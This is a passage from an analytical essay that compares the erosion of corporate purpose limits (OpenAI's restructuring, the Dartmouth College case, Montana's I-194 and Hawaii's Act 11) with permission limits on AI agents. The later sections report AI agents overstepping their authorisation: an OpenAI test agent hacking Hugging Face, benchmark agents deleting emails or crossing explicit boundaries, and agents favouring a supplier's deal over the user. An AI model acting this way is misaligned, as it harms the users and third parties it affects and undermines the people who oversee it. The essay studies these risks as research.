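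The verdict does not bind California's attorney general, who has ten years to bring a claim of this kind under state law. Bonta has since sued OpenAI over a different matter, a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 16 November he asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit as a defendant but relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which also apply to ordinary businesses. Delaware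 has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Did OpenAI keep its purpose or trade it away?

OpenAI defended its plans in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta that accused its critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The best argument in its favor is that a charity dependent on donations could probably not have built the most advanced AI systems, and would have had little say in how others built them. OpenAI's nonprofit now controls a company that builds such systems, and its stake is worth far more than everything donors gave.

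Critics doubt that the nonprofit's control over the business is real. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that it was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did try in November 2023, when it used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

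The two boards also overlap. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. OpenAI appointed the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. This met California's terms, but the other nine directors are still supposed to supervise themselves on most questions. *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a post by legal scholars on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, goes further and argues that such hybrids have the limitations of both forms without the strengths of either.

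The 2025 restructuring also changed what the nonprofit stands to receive. Under the 2019 arrangement, investors were to be paid up to a cap before the nonprofit shared in the rest. The cap was more than $250 billion in total, according to the court's order. The restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
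|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $340 billion | $90 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

On these figures, the nonprofit gained if OpenAI is moderately successful and lost if it becomes enormously profitable, the outcome the cap was meant for. The real comparison is less clear, because the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment alone was $60 billion and was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, so the total cap would soon have been much higher. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the company's value grows enough, and investors might have refused to invest more under the old terms.

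The nonprofit therefore kept legal control but gave up much of its claim on very large profits. Its original aim of open-source technology has received the least protection. The two states left that aim out of their terms, and Musk sued too late to enforce it.

### How much can regulators supervise?

State charity regulators have few staff. A 2016 study by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted the equivalent of 355 full-time staff overseeing charities in state offices across America. Nearly a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post. There are roughly a million public charities, or about 2,800 for each official, and many of those officials spend their time on registration.

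England's single regulator has had similar trouble. In the year to March 2013, the Charity Commission opened 15 formal inquiries, with more than 160,000 charities on its register. One registered charity, the Cup Trust, had claimed donations of £176 million, mostly through a tax avoidance scheme, and given about £55,000 to good causes. After criticism from Parliament and the National Audit Office, the Commission opened 64 inquiries the following year. These counts understate its work because most of its cases are informal, but a charity can apparently stray far from its purpose before anyone investigates.

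When only an attorney general can enforce a purpose limit, enforcement depends heavily on that office's budget and priorities. Giving donors the right to sue would help, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* describes a model bill that would give them that right. But donors can have their own motives, as OpenAI's lawyers said of Musk, and small donors can rarely afford a lawsuit.

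OpenAI got far more attention than most charities do. Delaware's review took over a year and used an investment bank, Moelis, and outside lawyers. If the nonprofit later wants to give up control, California may have only 21 days to examine the proposal before the nonprofit consents, although the period does not start until the state has all the material facts. The nonprofit must pay for experts to help the state examine the proposal. The agreement provides no such funding for checking whether the safety committee is doing its job between transactions.

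## Can a state take powers back from business corporations?

American legislatures widened the powers of business corporations by changing ordinary statutes, and they can try to narrow them in the same way. In 2026 Hawaii and Montana each passed a law to withdraw the power to spend money on elections from almost every organisation that operates in the state. The U.S. Constitution's protections for contracts and speech could block such laws.

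### The college that kept its charter

A royal charter created Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1769 and put it under twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1816 the state legislature renamed the college a university, raised the number of trustees to 21 and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. The old trustees sued the treasurer, William Woodward, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

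The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the old trustees in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The Constitution forbids states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract. Donors had given money on its terms, so the legislature could not change those terms without the trustees' consent.

Justice Story, who agreed with the result, pointed out that a state could avoid this problem by reserving the power to change a charter at the time of granting it. States soon did so. In 1828 New York made all future charters subject to "alteration, suspension and repeal", and in 1846 it put a similar rule in its constitution. New Jersey relied on such a reservation when it let old companies like A. P. Smith give money to universities.

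A reserved power does not let the state take a corporation's property. In 1872 Massachusetts repealed the charter of a Boston freight railway and let a new company take over the tracks if it paid for them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 1881, but said that the old company's shareholders and creditors kept their rights in its property. Apart from this protection for property, *Dartmouth College* is no longer much of an obstacle to a state that wants to narrow the powers of its business corporations.

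### Companies from other states

A state that limits only its own corporations gives them a reason to incorporate elsewhere, as the sugar refiners did in New Jersey. It therefore also needs power over companies chartered in other states.

The leading early case is *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839). A Georgia bank had bought bills of exchange, a kind of written promise to pay, in Alabama. Joseph Earle of Mobile refused to pay, arguing that a Georgia corporation could not make contracts in Alabama. Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that a corporation could not leave the state that created it, but held that its agents could do business in another state if that state allowed it. He presumed that Alabama did, because it had not said otherwise, and the bank won.

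Taney's reasoning implied that a state could refuse entry to an outside corporation, or set terms for it. The U.S. Supreme Court later limited the terms a state could set. Arkansas used to cancel the licence of any out-of-state company that moved a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one. In 1922 the Court held that a state could not require a company to give up a constitutional right as a condition of doing business there.

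### What Montana's voters passed

Tom Moore, a lawyer at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, devised the strategy behind both new laws. He wanted a way around *Citizens United* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech lets corporations spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates. Moore calls his idea "a genuinely new approach" that relies on basic corporation law, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026).

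Montana's law, printed in full in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, applies to every "artificial person", meaning an organisation that gets its existence, legal status or limited liability from the state. This includes companies, partnerships, nonprofits and trade associations, as well as organisations formed elsewhere that do business or hold property in Montana. Paying for political spending in Montana is enough to count as doing business there.

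These organisations keep all the powers "necessary or convenient" to their lawful purposes except "political spending power". That is the power to pay or contribute money "or anything of value" to support or oppose a candidate, a party, a political committee, or a question that officials have put to the voters. Political spending can never count as necessary or convenient, so a court could not find an implied power to make campaign donations the way New Jersey's court found one for the gift to Princeton. Lobbying legislators remains lawful.

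The law exempts individuals acting for themselves, public bodies, and genuine news, commentary and editorials, unless a party, candidate or political committee controls the publisher. It also lets political committees spend, which may create a loophole, because Montana's existing campaign law treats an organisation that only occasionally spends on elections as an "incidental" political committee. Read literally, the exception might cover a company because it had made the election spending that the law forbids. A judge would probably reject a reading that made the law pointless, but I-194 does not itself define "political committee".

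Suppose a bakery company in Billings buys $5,000 of radio advertising opposing a school tax on the local ballot. The contract is void from the beginning. The shareholders cannot ratify it, and the station cannot rely on estoppel, so it cannot collect if it ran the advertisements on credit. This revives the rule in *Ashbury* for one kind of contract and removes the protection that New York's courts gave to a seller who had already delivered.

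If the bakery paid in advance, the void contract matters less than the penalty. The bakery forfeits its "charter privileges", which include limited liability, so its owners might have to pay the bank out of their own savings. To recover them, the bakery must give up the full $5,000, certify that it will comply in future, and meet any further conditions the state sets. I-194 is unclear about who receives the $5,000. The secretary of state must write rules on notice and hearings, and the attorney general can sue to enforce the forfeiture.

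The forfeiture is the same for a $50 contribution as for a $5 million one, but it may affect a local business more than a national one. It covers only privileges that Montana confers, so the shareholders of a Delaware company would keep their limited liability. According to the ballot summary, a violator would lose "all privileges to do business in Montana". Permission to do business is not on the law's list of forfeited privileges, but the general definition is probably broad enough to include it.

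### Two drafts and a vote

Montana's voters had already banned corporate election spending in 1912, after mining magnates known as the Copper Kings had dominated the state's politics for decades. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2012 by five votes to four, because it saw no meaningful difference between the case and *Citizens United*. Jeff Mangan, a former state campaign regulator, launched the new plan in June 2025, according to KTVH's *Group aims to limit corporate political spending in Montana*.

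Mangan's group first proposed a state constitutional amendment that would have revoked every power of artificial persons and then granted back all but the power to spend on politics. Montana requires a separate vote on each constitutional amendment, and in January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court held in *Transparent Election Initiative v. Knudsen* that the draft contained at least two amendments. The draft would have left cooperatives and other organisations without any of their existing powers until the legislature acted, and a voter might want to stop corporate election spending without agreeing to that.

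Two days later Mangan submitted two shorter versions, a constitutional amendment and an ordinary statute. Business groups asked the Montana Supreme Court to stop the statute before it went to a vote. They argued that the state could not make "the privilege of doing business" depend on giving up First Amendment rights (Thomas 2026, *Group of Corporations, Industry Organizations Sue to Stop Anti-Dark Money Ballot Initiative*). The court rejected their challenge on 1 April.

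The amendment needed signatures from 10 per cent of voters and never reached the ballot. The statute, I-194, needed 5 per cent and qualified on 17 August, according to the Montana Secretary of State's *Proposed 2026 Ballot Issues*. It passed on 3 November with 65 per cent of the vote and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because it is a statute, the legislature can amend or repeal it.

### Hawaii's version

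Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, signed a similar law, Act 11, on 14 May 2026 (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons*, 2026). Hawaii already had a statute like Delaware's that protected contracts outside a company's powers. Act 11 removes that protection for political spending but keeps it for other contracts.

| | Montana (I-194) | Hawaii (Act 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Who passed it | Voters | Legislature |
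| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Contracts for political spending | Void | Void |
| Main penalty | Automatic forfeiture of privileges | Officials choose, from temporary suspension to dissolution |
| If courts exempt out-of-state companies | The rest can survive | The whole Act falls |

The last row reflects the old problem of companies moving away. If a court exempted companies from other states, only Hawaii's own businesses would be unable to spend on elections, and they could escape the ban by reincorporating elsewhere. Hawaii's legislators preferred having no law to that outcome. They also included a clause to discourage courts from giving the power back. If striking down one part of the Act would restore a corporation's power to spend on elections, the clause cancels the grant of powers to that whole class of organisations. Read literally, it could leave them unable to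 own property or sign a lease, though it is hard to imagine a court enforcing that.

### A power or a right?

Supporters of Act 11 and I-194 mainly argue that the measures do not regulate speech. KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics, other states work to* quotes the Center for American Progress as arguing that "without the power to do so, the right to do so has no meaning." A canal company chartered in 1820 also had no power to buy political advertisements, and nobody thought its charter violated the First Amendment. Supporters can also quote *Dartmouth College*, where Marshall wrote that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it.

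Justice William Rehnquist used the same passage in his dissent in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had barred banks and business corporations from spending on most referendums that did not materially affect their business. The majority struck down the law because it restricted speech that the public had an interest in hearing, whoever was speaking. Rehnquist replied that states created commercial corporations for economic purposes, which did not require the freedom to take part in politics.

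A passage in *Citizens United* is even more awkward for the supporters. The majority accepted that states give corporations special advantages, such as limited liability, but held that a state "cannot exact as the price of those special advantages" the loss of First Amendment rights. Supporters answer that a state demands nothing in exchange when it declines to grant a power. I-194's wording makes that answer harder to defend, because it describes the absence of political spending power as "a condition of state-conferred legal status".

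Both sides can quote the Montana Supreme Court. In April 2026 it said that Mangan's second constitutional draft "speaks only to powers, not rights". In June, in *Transparent Election Initiative v. Knudsen* (2026), it let the attorney general describe the same draft to voters as a prohibition, and compared the dispute to one over whether a glass is half full or half empty. The court was deciding whether the proposal and its description met the rules for ballot measures, and its view of the First Amendment would not bind a federal court.

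Hawaii's legislators drew a comparison with charities. Federal law bars tax-exempt charities from campaigning for candidates, and courts have upheld this ban because the charities receive a tax benefit. But when a federal appeals court upheld the ban in a case involving a church in 2000, it noted that the church could set up a related organisation that could create a political committee. The new laws also cover the related organisation, which weakens the comparison.

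The opponents have the better argument under current precedents. The canal company could not buy political advertisements because it could do nothing unrelated to canals, whereas a modern Montana company can do almost anything lawful except buy them. If withdrawing a power never restricted speech, a state could also decline to give newspaper companies the power to criticise the governor. The supporters' best hope is that the U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether a state must give corporations this power, and could limit *Citizens United*.

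Montana's claim to power over out-of-state companies is even weaker. *Bank of Augusta* concerned a bank doing ordinary business in Alabama. I-194 could cover a Delaware company with no office, property or customers in Montana just because it paid for an advertisement there, so its only connection with the state would be the speech in dispute.

### The lawsuits

The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a libertarian-leaning think tank, challenged Act 11 in federal court on 5 June 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business group, sued on 24 September. In its statement, *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), the Chamber called the law a sweeping ban on political speech. Both plaintiffs want an injunction before the law takes effect.

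Judge Leslie Kobayashi has both cases. She heard the Grassroot Institute's motion on 13 October and decided to rule on the Chamber's motion from the written arguments. She had not ruled on either motion by 13 November, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), a page run by a group that supports the law. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026) reports criticism of the law from liberals as well as conservatives.

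The office defending Hawaii's law opposed the bill. Attorney General Anne Lopez's staff had warned that the law would be difficult and costly to defend, as the Associated Press notes in *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling* (2026), but her office has contested the suits. Green is replacing Lopez, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask his nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands.

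Montana's law, I-194, drew a federal lawsuit within 48 hours of the vote. The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute, a conservative think tank, and the state Republican Party. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment and is too vague, according to Thomas (2026), in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*. The institute's president, Kendall Cotton, told Hansen, in *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations’ political spending*, that an organisation could lose its legal status for a Facebook post giving its opinion on a local tax. The exception for commentary would probably protect an ordinary post, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the organisation pays to promote. A small nonprofit may stay silent rather than risk its legal status.

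Even if the laws survive, they may not change elections much. Justin Levitt, a law professor who studies campaign finance, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that wealthy individuals such as Elon Musk spend far more than companies do. The bakery's owner could still buy the radio advertisements with her own money. Members of a union or a local nonprofit, who have less to spend individually, would find it harder to replace their organisation's spending.

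### Limits that companies choose

A benefit corporation accepts a broader purpose voluntarily, so it raises none of these constitutional problems. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and most states now have one. In Delaware, a public benefit corporation's charter must name at least one specific benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company materially affects.

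Suppose a coffee company's charter commits it to raising the incomes of coffee farmers, and its directors switch to a cheaper supplier that pays farmers less. The contract with the supplier is valid. The farmers cannot sue, and shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The shareholders would probably lose if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

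Many other states follow a model law that requires an annual report measuring the company's performance against an independent standard. The law also lets the founders give other people the right to sue, so the coffee company could give it to the farmers. But a court cannot award damages against the company for failing to produce the benefit.

Early research suggests that these commitments are weak. Haskell Murray, a law professor, found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he checked had published the required report. In a 2021 paper, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon examined the purposes of the most economically important public benefit corporations and judged most of those purposes too vague to have legal force. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary venture capital firms invest in such companies. These investors may value the public purpose,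 or they may not expect it to cost them much.

The commitment is also fairly easy to drop. A Delaware company once needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to give up its public benefit status. Since 2020, a simple majority has been enough unless its charter requires more.

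## What limits are put on AI agents today, and do they hold?

Anyone who hands work to an AI agent has to decide what it may do, as a legislature once did for a canal company. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket that a chatbot without tools could only suggest.

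Instructions to AI agents are often vague. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to start with $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The user doesn't say which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass some work to another agent.

### Three limits on one purchase

Suppose a bakery gives an AI agent a company card and access to its email. The owner tells the agent to "only book travel" and to spend at most $400 on a flight to a trade fair. The cheap seats have sold out, so the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $550.

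The agent has spent $150 more than its instruction allowed. An instruction is text that the model takes into account when it chooses its next step, and this text cannot block a payment by itself.

A technical permission determines which accounts and tools the agent can reach. The bakery's card had a $1,000 limit, so the payment went through. A $400 limit would have blocked the ticket but still let the agent spend $380 on a dough mixer. The owner could get a card that works only for travel. But the more tightly she restricts the agent, the more often she has to step in when it needs something she did not foresee.

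Legal authority determines what the agent can commit the bakery to. The instruction allowed $400 and the card allowed $1,000, but neither limit determines what the bakery owes. If the owner objects to the ticket, the airline will want to keep its $550, and a court may have to decide whether the bakery is bound. The term "scoped mandate" covers all three kinds of limit.

### Is the bakery bound?

If a human assistant had bought the ticket, a court would decide this under the law of agency. That law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The court would start with actual authority, which is what the principal has told the agent it may do.

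Actual authority includes implied authority to settle details the principal left out, much as a corporation's implied powers let a railway run a hotel. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. If the post has been unreliable, he can reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself. The bakery's assistant could likewise choose the airline but not raise the budget, and might owe the bakery $150.

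The airline could still rely on apparent authority, which depends on what the bakery led the airline to believe. The bakery had given the assistant its card, and the airline never saw the $400 limit, so the airline would probably win. A travel agency that had received a copy of the budget would have a weaker case, because it would have known the assistant was overspending.

The owner could also ratify the purchase, which means accepting it afterwards, either by telling the airline or by using the ticket once she knows what happened. She generally has to accept the whole bargain, so she cannot take the flight and pay only $400. The shareholders in *Ashbury* could not ratify the Belgian railway contract because their company had no capacity to make it, but a bakery has the capacity to buy a plane ticket.

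The $400 limit therefore gives the bakery a claim against its assistant but little protection against the airline. An English company's objects clause has worked similarly since 1991, binding the directors but rarely the people they deal with.

### Software that owes no duties

The main objection to applying these rules is that an AI system is not a legal agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, an agent must consent to act for the principal, and a comment describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Riedl and Desai point out that software gives no consent and cannot face the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents. They use agency law as a guide to policy and design, and warn against treating AI systems as equivalent to people.

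The objection is sound, but it makes the bakery's position worse. If the agent is only a tool, the ticket is the bakery's own purchase, as if the owner had pressed the wrong button. She can't argue that the buyer lacked authority, and she can't recover $150 from a computer program. She could try to claim against the program's supplier, but the supplier's terms of service may exclude liability. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, also recognises contracts that software forms without human review.

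Businesses that use AI to deal with customers face the same problem. Riedl and Desai mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate the passenger and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The lack of duties matters even when an agent stays within its budget. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai note that the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling disloyal agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well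 on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user can authorise an agent to visit a website whose owner wants to keep it out. In 2025 the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that could shop on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. That November, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also complained that the agent did not identify itself as an AI agent.

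The district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer's consent did not authorize access if the website's owner objected.

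The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the injunction aside on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Judge Milan Smith's opinion did not address authorisation, because he thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The federal law punishes "whoever", meaning a person or company, intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to decide who had used it.

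Amazon argued that Perplexity had accessed Amazon, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Those servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but they never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Amazon also relied on a 2016 decision against a company that kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

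He was also cautious because the law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken it, customers who asked the Assistant to shop might be guilty of helping.

The ruling supports the view that an agent's actions belong to its user, but only on a narrow point. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways or on different facts. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, and a customer who used one would then be responsible for breaking those terms.

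### How closely do users watch their agents?

The best data on how users set limits come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026 it asked users by default to approve actions such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's undated post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither percentage comes with a sample size, so the difference may not be a trend.

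Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

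Anthropic published this study to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. But the decline within sessions is good evidence of fatigue, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Anthropic says many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped requests for approval.

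Anthropic's February study looked at how this changes with experience, using people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next.)

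Anthropic interprets this as experienced users ceasing to approve each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports that interpretation, but the comparison is partly between different kinds of people. To reach 750 sessions in the five months before the study came out, a user had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

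The same study examined 998,481 actions taken through Anthropic's public interface for developers, nearly half of them in software engineering. It estimated that 73 per cent had a human involved in some way and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Claude made these classifications and could not see whether a customer had other safeguards.

Independent studies also find that people give agents standing permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 95.1 per cent of participants chose "always share" for at least one decision about their data. Fewer agreed to share after the agent made mistakes, and many then told it never to share information it did not need. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on the risk and their trust in it, but also on time and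 fatigue.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety. Still, one plan is easier to read properly than a hundred commands. Similarly, the coke supplier did not read his customer's objects clause because each order was too small to justify the effort.

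*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automated review they could not inspect.

### Do agents keep to their instructions?

If users approve almost everything, a lot depends on whether agents respect limits without being forced to. Incidents like the one that led California to sue OpenAI show that agents can cross a limit, but estimating how often and under what conditions requires tests.

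*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user asked, and turns them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some of them. The researchers left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so the instruction was the only limit on the agent.

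One study ran four models in 24 configurations, and agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across configurations. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Training against attacks may therefore do little for the bakery, whose agent faced a sold-out fare rather than an attack.

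Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks took an unauthorised action in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 per cent of its tasks, but only 40 per cent of its runs both completed the task and stayed within the limits.

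The weaker models crossed limits less often, partly because they did less of the work. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a limit in 3 per cent of runs but completed only 27 per cent of the tasks. A model that stops early has fewer chances to cross a limit, so it is hard to conclude that greater ability makes a model more likely to do so.

Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday behaviour. They kept a task only if agents took an unauthorised action in at least two of eight trial runs, which favours tasks where agents are likely to overstep. One of the two models used in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B, later had the highest violation rate of all. Human reviewers checked 20 tasks and judged the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them. But across a larger set, at least one model finished 86 per cent of the tasks without overstepping, so most of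 the violations were avoidable.

Some of that benchmark's limits are also debatable because they depend on professional norms that the user never states. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. A human assistant might claim implied authority to check the customer's record, but could hardly claim authority to read the manager's mail.

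*Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 benchmark study, notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer it. Stating the limits in the prompt changes the test, because the agent can then compare each action with the text. This should make the limits easier to follow, but agents still sometimes cross them when they block the goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 computer security tasks with explicit boundaries and made each task impossible to complete within them. Agents crossed the boundaries in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound for tasks that can be completed within the boundaries.

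| Study | Source of the limit | Could the agent succeed within it? | Runs that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The user's instruction | Yes | 11–27%, by configuration |
| Cao and colleagues | Professional norms and the rules of the setting | Usually | 3–61%, by model |
| *ScopeBench* | Explicit boundaries | No | 13–66%, by model |

These rates show that an instruction alone is an unreliable limit. They don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks where overstepping was possible and often tempting. If exceeding the $400 budget would be serious, the bakery's owner should set the limit on the card as well as in the instructions.

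In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so real users may give much less correction to an agent that consults them.

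## Would limits on AI agents erode as corporate purposes did?

The bakery's agent breaches a limit if it pays $550 for a flight after the owner has told it to spend at most $400. The limit erodes if the owner tires of such problems, raises the budget to $1,000, and later lets the agent buy whatever the bakery needs. An agent that stays within the wider limit does nothing wrong, so stricter enforcement would not restore the old limit.

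The corporate history is mainly evidence of how limits erode. Companies did exceed their purposes, as the dressmaker in *Jon Beauforte* did when it started making panels, but purpose limits disappeared because founders, judges and legislators lawfully widened them. The tests in which AI agents crossed their limits cannot show whether those limits will last.

Breaches can also erode limits. English reformers wanted to abolish ultra vires partly because companies that had exceeded their stated objects used the doctrine to avoid paying innocent suppliers. An owner might likewise widen an AI agent's permissions because the agent keeps reaching their limits, though an expensive mistake could make her tighten them.

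Corporate purposes widened partly because founders drafted their own clauses, courts implied further powers, lawmakers protected outsiders, states competed to charter companies, and few people could enforce the limits. Harris, Hilt and Pollman wrote about companies, not AI agents, so the comparisons below are inferences from the history, except where a named author draws the parallel.

### Who writes the permission?

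In *Cotman v Brougham*, the House of Lords reluctantly accepted a list of objects that a company's founders had made as wide as they could. The same could happen with AI agents if the people who gain from a broad permission also write it, and nobody with opposing interests has to agree.

The user usually decides what an agent can reach, and a broad grant saves her from interruptions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories, with a "classic" access token, a kind of digital key. If the token covers repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository she can access, though she may only have wanted it to fix one bug. Industry guidance recommends a specific scope for each agent, but this is hard to arrange for a general-purpose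 agent because its tasks vary.

Users can similarly give Claude Code broad approval in advance. These examples show that broad permissions are common, but not that they have become broader over time. GitHub also offers tokens with narrower permissions, so a careful user can grant less access.

AI agents do not normally draft their own limits, whereas Aaron Burr helped draft the Manhattan Company's. A user who grants an agent too many permissions bears much of the loss, although her employer or customers may suffer too. This changes if a model chooses the permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this choice may depend on a model in some systems. If the same model also does the work, it is in much the same position as Burr. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects advanced agents eventually to help shape law, including "the very rules that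 govern them".

### What does a vague task allow?

An agent given a vague task has something like a company's implied powers. It decides which steps would help, much as the directors in *Bell Houses* could. Its limits would erode in this way only if users or suppliers accepted its broad interpretations, so that later tasks began with wider permission.

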